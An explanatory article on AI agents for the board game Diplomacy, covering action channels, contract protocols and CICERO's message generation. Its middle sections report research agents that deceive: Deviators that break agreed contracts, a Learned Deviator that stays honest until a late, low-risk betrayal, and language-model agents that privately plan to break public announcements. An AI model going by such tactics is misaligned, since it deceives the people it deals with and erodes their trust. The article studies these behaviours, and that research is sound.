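# Free-form negotiation as an action channel in Diplomacy-playing AI agents

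## Diplomacy, and what counts as an action in it

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan Calhamer designed it in the 1950s. Each player commands the armies and fleets of one great power. The game uses no dice. Before every turn the players talk, usually in private, and make deals that the rules don't enforce. Then they all write secret orders for their units, and the orders don't have to match what they promised.

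AI researchers have worked on Diplomacy since the 1980s, though for most of that time their programs could not converse. In 2022 Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues presented CICERO in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. CICERO, built at Meta, negotiates in English and plays at the level of human players. Such an agent moves its own pieces and also writes to people to influence how they move theirs. Its goal and knowledge concern only the board game, but that does not settle whether its influence is also limited to the game.

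### The rules

The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centers. The powers are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Each begins with three centers and three units, except Russia, which has four of each. A power may keep as many units as it has centers, so a player who captures centers can have more units. The first to hold 18 centers wins outright. Many games end in a draw or at an agreed date, and then a scoring rule divides the points.

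Each game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn. On each turn a player gives every unit one order: hold, move, support, or convoy (a fleet carries an army across water). All players reveal their orders at the same time, and the rules alone determine the result.

Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), every unit has the same strength and a province holds only one unit. When one unit attacks another alone, the two are therefore tied and neither moves. To break the tie, another unit, belonging to any player, has to give up its own move to support the attack, which adds one to the attacker's strength.

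Suppose a German army is holding Burgundy and France orders its army in Paris to move there. Without support, the attack fails because each side has a strength of one. But England has an army in Belgium, which also borders Burgundy. If England orders that army to support the French move, France attacks with a strength of two, the French army enters Burgundy, and the German army must retreat or disband. England gains no territory and has used its army's turn to help France, presumably because France offered something in return.

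The arrangement is fragile. A support order has to name the exact move it supports, so if England writes "support Marseilles to Burgundy" and France attacks from Paris, the support has no effect. Germany can also cut the support by attacking Belgium from the Ruhr, even if that attack fails. England may also have written a different order. France learns which of these happened only when everyone's orders are revealed.

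### What players may say

Under the official rules, players "may say anything they wish" during negotiations, and neither spoken promises nor signed documents are binding. Players can go into another room, spread rumors, threaten, or pass on what a third player told them. Game theorists call this cheap talk, meaning communication that is free to send and doesn't commit the sender to anything. Renegade Game Studios' *Diplomacy Quick Start Rules* describes lying as part of the game but warns that a player who lies all the time will run out of allies. In the online games that CICERO played, all conversation was private and between two players.

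People also play the game with less talk, or with none. "Press" is the players' word for communication, and three variants matter here:

- **Full-press** Diplomacy is the standard game, with free conversation.
- **Restricted-press** Diplomacy replaces conversation with a fixed set of formal messages, such as a proposal of peace. Researchers devised it for programs that could not handle language.
- **No-press** Diplomacy allows no messages at all.

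Most Diplomacy players seem to prefer games in which they can talk. Of the 156,468 online games collected for *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019), 105,266 were games with private messages and 33,279 were no-press games on the standard map.

### Two channels

An agent's *action space* is the set of things it can do at a given moment. A *channel* is one route by which its outputs take effect. A chess program has one channel. On each turn it picks from fewer than 100 legal moves, each of which changes the board. It may well unsettle a human opponent, but only through the moves it makes.

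A full-press Diplomacy agent has two channels, orders and messages. Orders go to the rules, messages to a person. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, point out that full-press and no-press Diplomacy have an identical move phase, so that negotiation alters the game only if it leads somebody to choose different orders. This is easy to write down. Let *s* be the current board and *a*₁, …, *a*₇ the orders of the seven players. The next board is

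*s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*₁, …, *a*₇),

where the rules fix the function *f*. No message appears in it. What a message *m* can change is π(*a* | *s*, *m*), the probability that a player who sees board *s* and has read *m* will choose orders *a*. Such a probability distribution over the actions open to a player is called a *policy*. An agent sets its own policy. By talking, it can shift the policies of the other six.

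In an example from the official rulebook, the Russian player tells the German player that the Russian army is about to leave Prussia. Germany therefore orders an army from Berlin into Prussia and a fleet from Kiel into Berlin behind it. But the Russian player was lying. The army in Prussia holds, so neither German unit can move. The lie made Germany lose a turn only by influencing the two orders that the German player wrote.

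Orders can also carry messages, so the two channels are not fully separate, and banning talk narrows the message channel without quite closing it. Paquette and colleagues describe how no-press players propose an alliance by supporting another player's unit unasked, or suggest a draw by trying to convoy units to Switzerland, which no unit may enter. Some players write impossible orders on purpose. If Russia orders an army in St. Petersburg to support a move from Paris to London, when the army is nowhere near either, the order can only be a hint that France should attack England.

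*Domain narrowness* means that an agent's goal and knowledge concern one limited subject, while *confinement* means that its actions can affect only a limited part of the world. A chess program has both properties. A general-purpose language model whose only output is a chess move would be confined without being narrow. An agent trained for full-press Diplomacy is narrow, and its orders are confined to the board, but its messages may not be confined because they reach people.

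### How large the channels are

Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, measured the order channel by replaying 21,831 human games and counting the legal orders at each turn. Their often-cited range of 10²¹ to 10⁶⁴ possibilities per turn covers all seven players together. A single player who has not yet won has at most 17 units, and an average of 26 valid orders for each would give about 10²⁴ combinations.

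For the second channel, one can count the possible strings of text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. CICERO used GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) report in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that they added 109 more for things like the names of powers and places. A message of 20 tokens is roughly one sentence, and there are about 50,000²⁰ possible strings of that length.

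| What is counted | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Legal moves on one turn of chess | under 100 |
| Orders for one Diplomacy player with 17 units | about 10²⁴ |
| Joint orders of all seven players, first turn | about 2 × 10²² |
| Joint orders of all seven players, median movement turn | about 6 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Joint orders of all seven players, largest turn found | about 2 × 10⁶⁴ |
| Strings of 20 tokens | about 10⁹⁴ |

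So one short sentence offers far more possibilities than the busiest turn on the board, but little follows from this, because nearly all of the 10⁹⁴ strings are gibberish and many of the rest are different ways of asking for the same thing. The order counts are inflated too. Anthony and colleagues note that many combinations of orders lead to the same position, for instance when a unit supports a move that nobody opposes.

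The more important reason is that the size of a channel is a poor guide to what it can do. If a chess program had to announce its moves in free prose, to a clerk who looked for a legal move in the text and ignored the rest, it would have 10⁹⁴ sentences available but still fewer than 100 possible effects. A Diplomacy agent that could send only "yes" or "no" might be asked by another player whether a border is safe to leave unguarded, and that player's army movements would depend on the answer.

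The important difference between an order and a message is who or what receives it. The rules of Diplomacy only process legal orders, while a human reader can believe a message, resent it, remember it next year or forward it to the player of Turkey. Messages affect the board only through the legal orders that players submit, so talk cannot produce a position that silent players could not have reached, though it can make some positions much more likely. No rulebook lists what a person can do away from the board.

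### Why self-play is not enough

*Self-play*, the method that produced the strongest chess and Go programs, does not carry over to negotiation, and it already has trouble with orders. Copies of an agent play one another, and the agent typically uses the results to improve a policy and a *value function*, which estimates the score a player can expect from a position.

Self-play works in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because suitable algorithms converge to a minimax equilibrium strategy. In a balanced game, this strategy does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, so the agent needs no experience with human players.

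That guarantee no longer holds once players need each other. In the Burgundy example, France could dislodge the German army by attacking from Paris with English support, or England could do so by attacking from Belgium with French support. But if both players order a support, nobody attacks, and if both attack, they block each other. Copies of a single agent will settle on some convention for such cases, but the reward doesn't favor the one that people use.

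*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned entirely by self-play, without human games. In a two-player variant, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 87% over 26 games (78% after a correction for noise). In the seven-player game, a player's score was the square of its number of centers divided by the sum of all players' squares, so seven equal players would average about 14.3%. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, scored 11.0%, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%.

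The 11% score may be weak evidence, because SearchBot is not a person and 11% is not so far below par. A second DORA, which the team trained in the same way from a different random start, provides stronger evidence. When one of the two played among six copies of the other, it scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which one was alone. Neither run involved humans, yet the two agents had learned incompatible ways of playing. The starting point mattered a great deal. When the team began from networks trained on human games and stopped self-play from changing which moves the agent considered, the agent scored 36.3% against six SearchBots.

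A year later, DORA faced human opponents. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. DORA came 32nd of the 43 entrants who played at least five games. Its average score of 13%, with a standard error of three points, was about an average player's share but far from champion level. A version of the team's new agent, Diplodocus, came first with 27%. Diplodocus also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for deviating from what humans would do.

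Language makes the problem worse. In the 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues argue that a self-play agent with a free-form channel and no human data would almost certainly not arrive at English. Copies of an agent that cooperate using one code could swap its words at random and earn exactly the same reward, as long as every copy made the same swap. The reward therefore doesn't favor English over the astronomical number of other possible codes.

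Experiments with simpler games suggest the same. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) cites earlier work in which agents invented codes that people could not interpret, and in which agents that began with natural language drifted away from it. The paper's own results are more encouraging. The researchers had copies of GPT-3.5, a language model that already wrote fluent English, bargain over a few books, hats and balls. After each round of 500 games, they trained the model further on the dialogues with above-average scores. With human partners, its average score rose from 0.8 to 4.9 out of 10 when each side bargained for itself, and from 4.6 to 11.6 out of 19 when the two shared their points.

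Much of that gain came from reaching valid agreements and no longer inventing items. Liao and colleagues found no sign that the model had learned negotiating tactics, and in the shared-points game its results with humans began to fall again before the tenth round. Self-play can improve how an agent uses a language it already has, at least for a while, but the model had first learned that language from text that people wrote.

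## Negotiation through a fixed menu of agreements

Several restricted-press programs have used the Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE), which a group of programmers created in 2002. It gives programs a server to play on and a formal language to bargain in. The language consists of three-letter tokens with fixed meanings. For example, PRP (PCE (ENG FRA)) proposes peace between England and France. DAIDE's specification, *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax*, arranges the language in levels. Level 10 covers peace and alliances, and level 20 adds proposals for particular orders. Higher levels add conditional offers, accusations, apologies and forwarded messages, which may be forged. Free text comes last, at level 8000. Few programs got past the lowest levels. Albert was one of the programs that did negotiate, and *Coding Press*, its programmer's notes, describes a peace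 agreement as the basic start to a relationship.

### How agents agree on a contract

The fullest study of this kind of negotiation used an even smaller menu. Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind started with no-press agents that had learned from human games and then improved through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They added a procedure for making contracts without changing the agents' playing skill.

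A contract restricts the orders that two players may give on the next turn. It can be written *D* = (*R*ᵢ, *R*ⱼ), where *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ are the sets of orders it allows players *i* and *j* to give. A player who gives an order outside their set breaks the contract. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives an example in which Red must move from Piedmont to Marseilles and may not move from the Ruhr to Burgundy, while Green must move from Brest to Gascony.

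The team tested two protocols. In the first, Mutual Proposal, the only contract available is peace. Two players at peace may not move into each other's provinces, occupy each other's supply centers or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it. To decide whether to propose peace, an agent simulates the next turn many times with the contract and many times without it. It uses a value function to estimate its chance of winning from each resulting position, and proposes peace if the average is higher with the contract.

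In the second protocol, Propose-Choose, a contract lists the exact orders for every unit belonging to the two players. Each player may send one proposal to each of the others, and then chooses one contract from those it has sent or received. A deal is made only if both partners choose the same contract, so a greedy proposal tends to lose to a better offer from another player.

There are far too many possible contracts to check them all. The agent samples plausible orders for itself and its partner, keeps the most promising on each side, and scores every pairing using the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two players' chances of winning under the contract, and *d*₁⁰ and *d*₂⁰ their chances without it, the score is

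(*d*₁ − *d*₁⁰) × (*d*₂ − *d*₂⁰),

where any loss counts as zero. A contract that does nothing for one side thus scores zero, and of two contracts with the same total gain, the more even one scores higher.

Take the Burgundy position again, with a German army in Burgundy, a French army in Paris and an English army in Belgium, and add a French fleet in the English Channel. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that without a deal France has a 14% chance of winning the game and England 15%, and that France is considering three contracts:

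| Contract | France | England | Gains in points | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| England supports France into Burgundy; the French fleet stays in the Channel | 21% | 15.5% | 7 and 0.5 | 3.5 |
| England supports France into Burgundy; the French fleet leaves for the Mid-Atlantic | 19% | 18% | 5 and 3 | 15 |
| France supports England into Burgundy; the French fleet stays in the Channel | 16% | 21% | 2 and 6 | 12 |

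France would do best under the contract in the top row, but England has little reason to accept it. The contract in the middle row has the highest score, so France would propose that one, under which England supports France's attack and the French fleet leaves the Channel.

This ignores the deals England could make with other players. Before proposing anything, the agent simulates bargaining among all the players and adjusts each player's no-deal figure to reflect its best alternative. If Germany could offer England a deal worth 17%, the middle contract would gain England only one point and its score would drop to 5. The bottom contract would score 2 × 4 = 8, so France would now offer to help England take Burgundy.

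### How much the contracts help

Kramár and colleagues mixed negotiating and silent agents in every proportion and measured win rates over 10,000 games. Both kinds chose their orders by the same method, so only the negotiation differed. With peace contracts, the negotiators won up to 1.56 times as often as the silent agents. With full contracts, they won up to 2.49 times as often, presumably because a full contract can arrange a supported attack, while a peace contract can only rule attacks out.

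The advantage grew with the number of negotiators at the table, but the ratio overstates how much each one gains. If six negotiators face one silent agent that cannot make deals, and every game has a winner, a ratio of 2.49 means that each negotiator wins about 15.6% of games and the silent agent wins about 6.3%. An even share would be 14.3%, so each negotiator gains about 1.3 percentage points while the silent agent loses about 8.

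### When contracts stop binding

In those games the agents always kept their contracts. The rules of Diplomacy don't require that, so the team built agents called Deviators, which make deals exactly as the honest negotiators do but may then break them. A *Simple Deviator* picks its orders as if it had agreed to nothing. A *Conditional Deviator* assumes its partner will keep the contract, and breaks it if its best orders overall look even slightly better than its best orders within the contract.

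Suppose France and England have agreed to the bottom contract in the table. Under it, England's army moves from Belgium to Burgundy with French support, and the French fleet stays in the English Channel. But the fleet could instead move into Belgium, a supply center that is about to be empty. If France is a Conditional Deviator and estimates its chance of winning at 16% if it keeps the agreement and 20% if it takes Belgium, it takes Belgium. This move depends on the contract, because England would have had less reason to leave Belgium without it.

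Simple Deviators clearly beat the honest negotiators, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as their victims. But these victims were unusually easy to exploit, because they kept making contracts with a player that had cheated them on every previous turn and kept planning as though it would comply. The result is therefore an estimate of how much an agent gains by cheating partners that, unlike people, never learn.

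The team then gave the honest agents two ways to respond to broken contracts. *Binary Negotiators* make no more deals with a player that has broken a contract with them. *Sanctioning Agents* also try to hurt that player. For the rest of the game, they choose orders that maximize their own chance of winning minus that player's. Suppose France has broken a contract with England, a Sanctioning Agent. England can choose orders that leave it with an 18% chance of winning and France with 19%, or orders that leave it with 17% and France with 14%. It chooses the second set because the difference is 3 points rather than −1, giving up one point of its own to lower France's chance by five.

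Refusing further deals with Conditional Deviators greatly reduced their advantage and sometimes reversed it. Sanctions worked even better. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered the Deviators, a Deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent did.

A cleverer agent, the *Learned Deviator*, keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one exceeds a threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. Kramár and colleagues searched for the best pair of thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents, playing over 40,000 games for each pair.

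| Best Learned Deviator | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Win rate in games with a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over a Sanctioning Agent, all games | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The agent ended up honest nearly all the time but gained a slight advantage by cheating late in a few games. Some human players also keep their promises until one decisive betrayal. The agent broke contracts only when the other players were in a poor position to stop it, so the 53% win rate does not measure how much a breach itself helps.

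Sanctions also do not guarantee that agents will keep honoring agreements. Punishing a deviator leaves the punisher worse off, so agents that kept learning might stop punishing or start to deviate themselves. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is close to stable but not fully so, and they suggest that repeated games or a reputation system might be needed to keep the agents honest.

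### Deception without free language

None of these agents can write sentences, and under Mutual Proposal an agent can only tell another whether it proposes peace. A Deviator still gains by misleading its partner about its next move, because the partner relies on the agreement and the Deviator is free to give other orders. If the software removes that freedom, agents cannot mislead each other in this way even with a larger vocabulary. *Agent Madoff* (2019) describes BANDANA, a framework for Diplomacy programs that negotiate. Its agents can propose orders for particular units in particular seasons, but they cannot break a deal once they have made it, so they cannot make a false promise about those orders.

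Deception and the openness of the channel are separate properties. An agent could write freely and promise only what it went on to do, and limiting an agent to a menu doesn't make it honest. Finding that an agent misled someone therefore doesn't show that it needed free language to do so.

A fixed menu also leaves room for agents to make promises they already plan to break. A Deviator arguably breaks promises without quite lying, because it negotiates just as an honest agent would and considers a breach only after the deal is done. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language-model agents play six simple games, such as ordering a cheap or an expensive meal when the table splits the bill. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced one of the game's few actions to the group, and then acted. Agents broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements,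 depending on the model and the game. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the breaches were already in the private plan.

GPT-5.2 was an exception in a game where one player has to volunteer to take a loss for the group. Only 4.5% of its breaches in that game were in its plan. A written plan may also be a poor record of what produced the action. Breaking an announcement doesn't always hurt anyone, either. Five copies of Llama 4 Maverick kept announcing that they would order the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one, and all ended up better off than five copies of GPT-5.2 that ordered the expensive one.

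How researchers set up the promise also matters. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of cases. But the experimenters had assigned those announcements, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model would make a promise in order to mislead.

### What free language adds

DAIDE's menu already covers a wide range of messages. A program can demand that another explain why its moves don't match its messages, and the listed answers include admitting the mismatch, denying having sent the message, insisting that there is no conflict, and apologizing. Human players can also make excuses that no DAIDE token can express. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) mentions the player who covers up a deliberate betrayal by claiming to have "typed in their order wrong, sorry!", an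 excuse that other players can't confirm or refute from the board.

Free language also makes it harder to tell whether a player has broken a promise. Kramár's agents only had to check whether a partner's orders were in the permitted set. Wongkamjan and colleagues annotated 8,878 utterances from human games and found that 4,412 expressed no intention about moves and only 598 contained complete information. Another 3,306 left out details such as the type or location of a unit, which the reader had to work out from the position. If Russia promises to "stay out of your way in the north" and then moves a fleet to the Gulf of Bothnia, Germany has to judge whether that was a betrayal, and Russia can argue that it wasn't.

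Free-form negotiation also lets a player's reputation spread. A Sanctioning Agent reacts only when a player breaks a contract with that agent itself, so if France is a Deviator and cheats England, it still has a clean record with Turkey. In conversation, England can tell Turkey what happened, or France can get to Turkey first with a different story. The contracts covered only the next turn, so they could not include a promise of help next year or a threat of revenge. DAIDE's higher levels allow some of this, including talk about future turns and favors owed, but only in set forms.

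People also give reasons and appeal to feelings. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label the messages in about 4,000 human games for eight tactics. All eight correlated positively with gaining supply centers in the same year. The correlation was strongest for talk about moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). It was about 0.18 for both reasoning and apologies, and weakest for sharing personal thoughts and feelings (0.13).

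These correlations are weak, and causation could run the other way, because a player who is doing well may have more neighbors who want to talk. Players who wrote more also used more of every tactic, though the team tried to adjust for length. The study shows how much of human negotiation falls outside a list of orders. For example, a program limited to peace contracts can't compliment a player on last year's attack or reassure one who is losing.

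Finally, free language lets players talk about things that have nothing to do with the game. DAIDE's negotiation tokens refer to powers, provinces, units, turns, and what players have said, believe or have agreed about them. In English, a player can ask how someone's day is going, and Wongkamjan and colleagues found a few messages like this. A player could also claim to have a sick child, or offer a favor in a different game next month.

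## How CICERO turns a plan into a message

Kramár and colleagues' agents could score a contract directly because it was a list of orders, but an agent that negotiates in English needs some way to connect its sentences to orders. CICERO does this with an *intent*, a list of planned orders for itself and for the player it is writing to. A planning module chooses the orders, and a language model takes them as one of its inputs and writes a message to match. The term "intent" refers to this input and doesn't imply a state of mind.

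Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022), the announcement of the agent, gives an example that fits the Burgundy position. CICERO, playing France, plans to enter Burgundy with English support and might ask England, "Hi England! Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?" To produce this message, CICERO first predicts what every player will do, given the board and its conversations so far. It refines those predictions by planning and picks an intent. The language model writes several candidate messages for that intent, and filters remove any that look nonsensical, inconsistent or unwise.

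### Training a model to write from orders

CICERO's language model started as R2C2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that had already learned from text on the internet. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it further to predict each message in human games from webDiplomacy.net, a site where people play Diplomacy online. They obtained 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included dialogue, with 12,901,662 messages in all.

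For every message, the model received the sender's conversations with all six other players, the position, the recent orders, the sender's rating on a scale from 1 to 5, and an intent. Let *x* stand for everything except the intent, *z* for the intent, and *y*₁, *y*₂, … for the tokens of the message. Training adjusted the model to make

Σₖ log *p*(*y*ₖ | *x*, *z*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ₋₁)

as large as possible, which means making the words that the human wrote as probable as possible. During play, CICERO always set the rating to 5, so that the model would imitate the better players.

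The game records contain players' messages and their orders at the end of the turn, but not their intents, meaning what they were planning when they wrote each message. The team could have used the final orders as the intent, but that label would be wrong whenever the sender was lying, or was sincere but changed plans after a later conversation.

So the team trained a second model, the *intent model*, to read a conversation and predict the orders it implies. To train it on players who did what they said, they needed a way to find such players among thousands of games. Brown and colleagues describe the method in the supplement. For each turn, a dialogue model estimated how likely the next turn was to open with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The team dropped the 5% of turns with the highest estimates and called the rest the "truthful" subset. This test is rough because it can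 only detect lies that people tend to complain about.

The intent model then labelled every message in the dialogue data. For each label, it read the conversation only up to that message, so later changes of plan could not affect the label. The team also added two invented messages after it, in which the sender and the recipient each say, "I've entered those orders," so that the model would treat the message as settled. If France asks Germany to move from Munich to Burgundy, the label for Germany should include that move, even if the person playing Germany refused a minute later.

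Suppose Germany tells France, "I'm leaving my army in Munich," but then orders that army to attack Burgundy. The intent model reads only the reassuring message and the two confirmations, so it will probably predict that the army holds in Munich. With that prediction as the label, the dialogue model learns to write "I'm leaving my army in Munich" when the plan is to leave it there, so the human's lie becomes an example of an honest message. If the final orders were the label, the model would instead learn to send France reassuring messages when the plan is to attack Burgundy.

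The text that CICERO learned to imitate still contained lies. The 5% cut applied only to the intent model, while the dialogue model trained on all the messages except 20,563 that the team kept back for testing. Relabelling can't correct every lie, because an intent lists only the sender's and recipient's orders. If Germany falsely tells France that Italy is planning an attack, no label for Germany's and France's orders can make the sentence true.

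To test the labels, the team labeled 194 messages by hand with the orders they referred to, then counted how often the predicted orders included them. A basic version of the intent model scored 77%. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue raised this to 87%, adding the invented confirmations raised it to 93%, and training on the truthful subset raised it to 97%. The last gain is about eight messages, so the test is weak evidence that filtering out suspected lies helped, though it is better evidence that the labels as a whole match the text.

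A sample input in the supplement, in which Turkey writes to Austria, shows what the dialogue model had to learn. In the intent, a Turkish fleet moves from the Aegean Sea to the Ionian Sea with support from an Austrian fleet in Greece. The message asks Austria for that support and gives the reason that Turkey can't have Italy in the Aegean. Only the request comes from the intent. CICERO's planner never supplies reasons, so when CICERO gives one, the language model has produced it by imitating how people argue in similar positions.

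The team considered richer intents that would also specify a tone, third parties' orders or which orders to discuss. They rejected them because they are harder to label in human messages and harder for a planner to choose.

### Why CICERO doesn't just imitate people

To choose an intent, CICERO has to predict what the other players will do. The simplest method is a model trained on human games to predict orders from the board and the conversation. CICERO uses such a model's predictions as its *anchor policy*, the starting point for planning.

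An imitation model on its own is easy to fool. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the model plays England and gives a 94% probability to convoying an army to Norway. Russia would much prefer the army to go to Belgium, so it writes, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England never agreed to this, but the model now gives an 85% probability to a convoy to Belgium. In human games, people usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the model has learned that the thanks and the move go together, but not which causes which.

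CICERO therefore also considers what each player stands to gain. It uses an algorithm called piKL, which assumes that a player wants a high score but also tends to behave as people usually do in such a position. "KL" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a policy π and an anchor policy τ, it is

*D*(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(*a*) log(π(*a*) / τ(*a*)).

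This is zero when the two policies are the same, and grows as π puts more weight on actions that τ treats as unlikely. piKL assumes that each player is looking for the policy that maximizes

*U*(π) = *u*(π) − λ *D*(π ‖ τ),

where *u*(π) is the player's expected score and the number λ, the *anchor strength*, sets how much it costs to depart from the anchor. If the other players' policies are fixed and *Q*(*a*) is the expected score from action *a*, the best policy has a simple form:

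π(*a*) is proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*) / λ).

Setting the derivative of *U* to zero while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 gives this formula. It starts from what people usually do and shifts probability toward actions that score higher. A score advantage of λ multiplies the odds of an action by *e*, about 2.7.

In the Burgundy position, CICERO plays France and England has an army in Belgium. In this example, which uses invented numbers, England can only hold or support France. People in England's place hold 80% of the time, so the anchor is (0.8, 0.2). England's expected score is 0.10 if it holds and 0.14 if it supports France, perhaps because France has offered something in return.

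With λ = 0.1, the weight for holding is 0.8 × *e*¹ ≈ 2.17 and the weight for supporting is 0.2 × *e*¹·⁴ ≈ 0.81. Dividing each by their sum gives (0.73, 0.27). Support is a little more likely than under the anchor, but England will probably still hold. With λ = 0.01, the same advantage of 0.04 adds ten times as much to the exponent, and the prediction is (0.07, 0.93).

The first prediction stays so close to the anchor because the utility formula penalizes moving away from it. If England always supported France, its expected score would be 0.14, but the penalty would be 0.1 × log 5, or about 0.16, leaving a utility of −0.02. Copying the anchor exactly incurs no penalty and gives a utility of 0.108. The mixture of 73% and 27% gives slightly more, 0.109.

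Messages affect the calculation through the anchor, because the imitation model takes the conversation as input. If England writes that it will support France and this shifts the anchor to (0.2, 0.8), the prediction with λ = 0.1 becomes (0.14, 0.86). The values of the two actions haven't changed, so the message alone has raised CICERO's estimate of English support from 27% to 86%.

CICERO allows λ to differ between players, drawing it from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, each about three times the one before. In their earlier work on no-press Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues suggest treating each value as a type of player. A player with a high λ plays much as people usually do, while one with a low λ goes after the best score. The table gives the predicted chance that England supports France in three situations, for single values of λ and for an average over the six.

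| Situation | Anchor (hold, support) | England's score (hold, support) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | Average of six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| England has promised nothing | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.10, 0.14 | 27% | 93% | 65% |
| England promises support, which would help it | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.10, 0.14 | 86% | over 99% | 94% |
| England promises support, which would hurt it | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.14, 0.10 | 73% | 7% | 35% |

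Even if the two promises are worded identically, CICERO relies much more on the one England has an interest in keeping. This is how it deals with possible lies during play, and it has no component that labels incoming messages as true or false.

Bakhtin and colleagues show the same thing in a full position, where CICERO, playing France, has proposed that it and England stop fighting. If England agrees to withdraw its fleet from the English Channel in return for a French withdrawal, CICERO predicts an 85% chance that the fleet will leave, and it pulls back its own. If England replies that it can't trust France, CICERO predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack, and it attacks Edinburgh. If England agrees to leave on the condition that France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland, CICERO pulls back its fleet but keeps the armies on the coast, because moving them would leave France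 too exposed.

The evidence for piKL comes mostly from games without messages. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested how well it predicted the orders in 226 human no-press games. With λ = 0.1, piKL was about as accurate as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six imitation agents. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than planning with no anchor and predicted human orders better. DORA, the agent that learned by self-play alone, predicted only 29.1% of human unit orders. A moderate pull toward human behavior therefore seems to weaken play little or not at all. The study doesn't show how well the method handles promises, because players couldn't make them in these games.

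*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reuses the general form of this formula. It trains a language model to choose orders one unit at a time, with a piKL policy as the target. The model outperformed CICERO in no-press games with about 1.5% of the training data, although the researchers had to estimate CICERO's data from its use of computer chips. DipLLM writes orders as text but sends no messages, so it uses piKL only to choose orders.

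### From two actions to seven players

In a real game the other players' policies are not fixed. England's best order depends on what France will do, and France's on what England will do. piKL handles this by repetition. In each round it works out a new policy for every player from the formula above, using the policies from earlier rounds to calculate the scores. It then averages the new policy with the old ones:

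πᵗ = ((*t* − 1)/*t*) πᵗ⁻¹ + (1/*t*) π_newᵗ,

where *t* is the number of the round. Later rounds therefore change the average less and less, and the predictions settle down.

CICERO can't evaluate every possible set of orders, so it picks 35 for each player. Some candidates come from the imitation model and others from a policy trained through self-play, which can suggest good moves that people rarely make. CICERO keeps the candidates that look most likely given the conversation, so the planner may never evaluate an excellent move that no person would make there.

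If CICERO and England privately agree to attack Germany, CICERO's prediction of Germany's moves must not depend on that agreement, because Germany doesn't know about it. CICERO therefore runs piKL separately with each of the other six players, for 256 rounds each, and bases each run only on the messages between CICERO and that player.

Predicting the six other players' orders separately can still miss deals between them. For example, Germany and Italy may have agreed to attack either Marseilles or Burgundy together. CICERO can't tell which, but their orders will probably match. To account for this, it draws 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders and gives more weight to those that fit together the way coordinated orders usually do. It learned these patterns from human games, where the effects of private deals can be seen in the orders even without reading the messages.

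All of these steps rely on a value function, which the team trained through self-play with a penalty for departing from human behavior. The copies of CICERO exchanged no messages during this training because simulating millions of conversations would have taken too much computation. The value function takes the board and recent orders as input, but no messages, and predicts each player's final score. In simulated games against six imitation agents, CICERO averaged 32.0% with this value function and 25.8% with one trained only on human games.

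### Choosing what to write about

Once the planner has finished, CICERO needs an intent with two halves, its own orders and the recipient's.

CICERO's own half is the single set of orders it plans to play at that moment. The designers used its real plan, rather than a separate set of orders chosen just to talk about, because this makes coordination easier and keeps what it writes closer to what it does, though that doesn't necessarily make CICERO honest. However, a message based on a real plan to attack a player may warn that player, and the language model has few examples of such messages to learn from because people seldom announce an attack to its target. The filters are there partly to catch these messages.

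For the recipient's half, CICERO chooses the orders that are best for itself from those the recipient might plausibly give. Orders count as plausible if they are at least one-tenth as likely as the recipient's most likely orders, according to both the planner and a model that estimates which orders people would talk about at this point in the conversation. If no orders pass both tests, CICERO uses the ones that people would be most likely to talk about.

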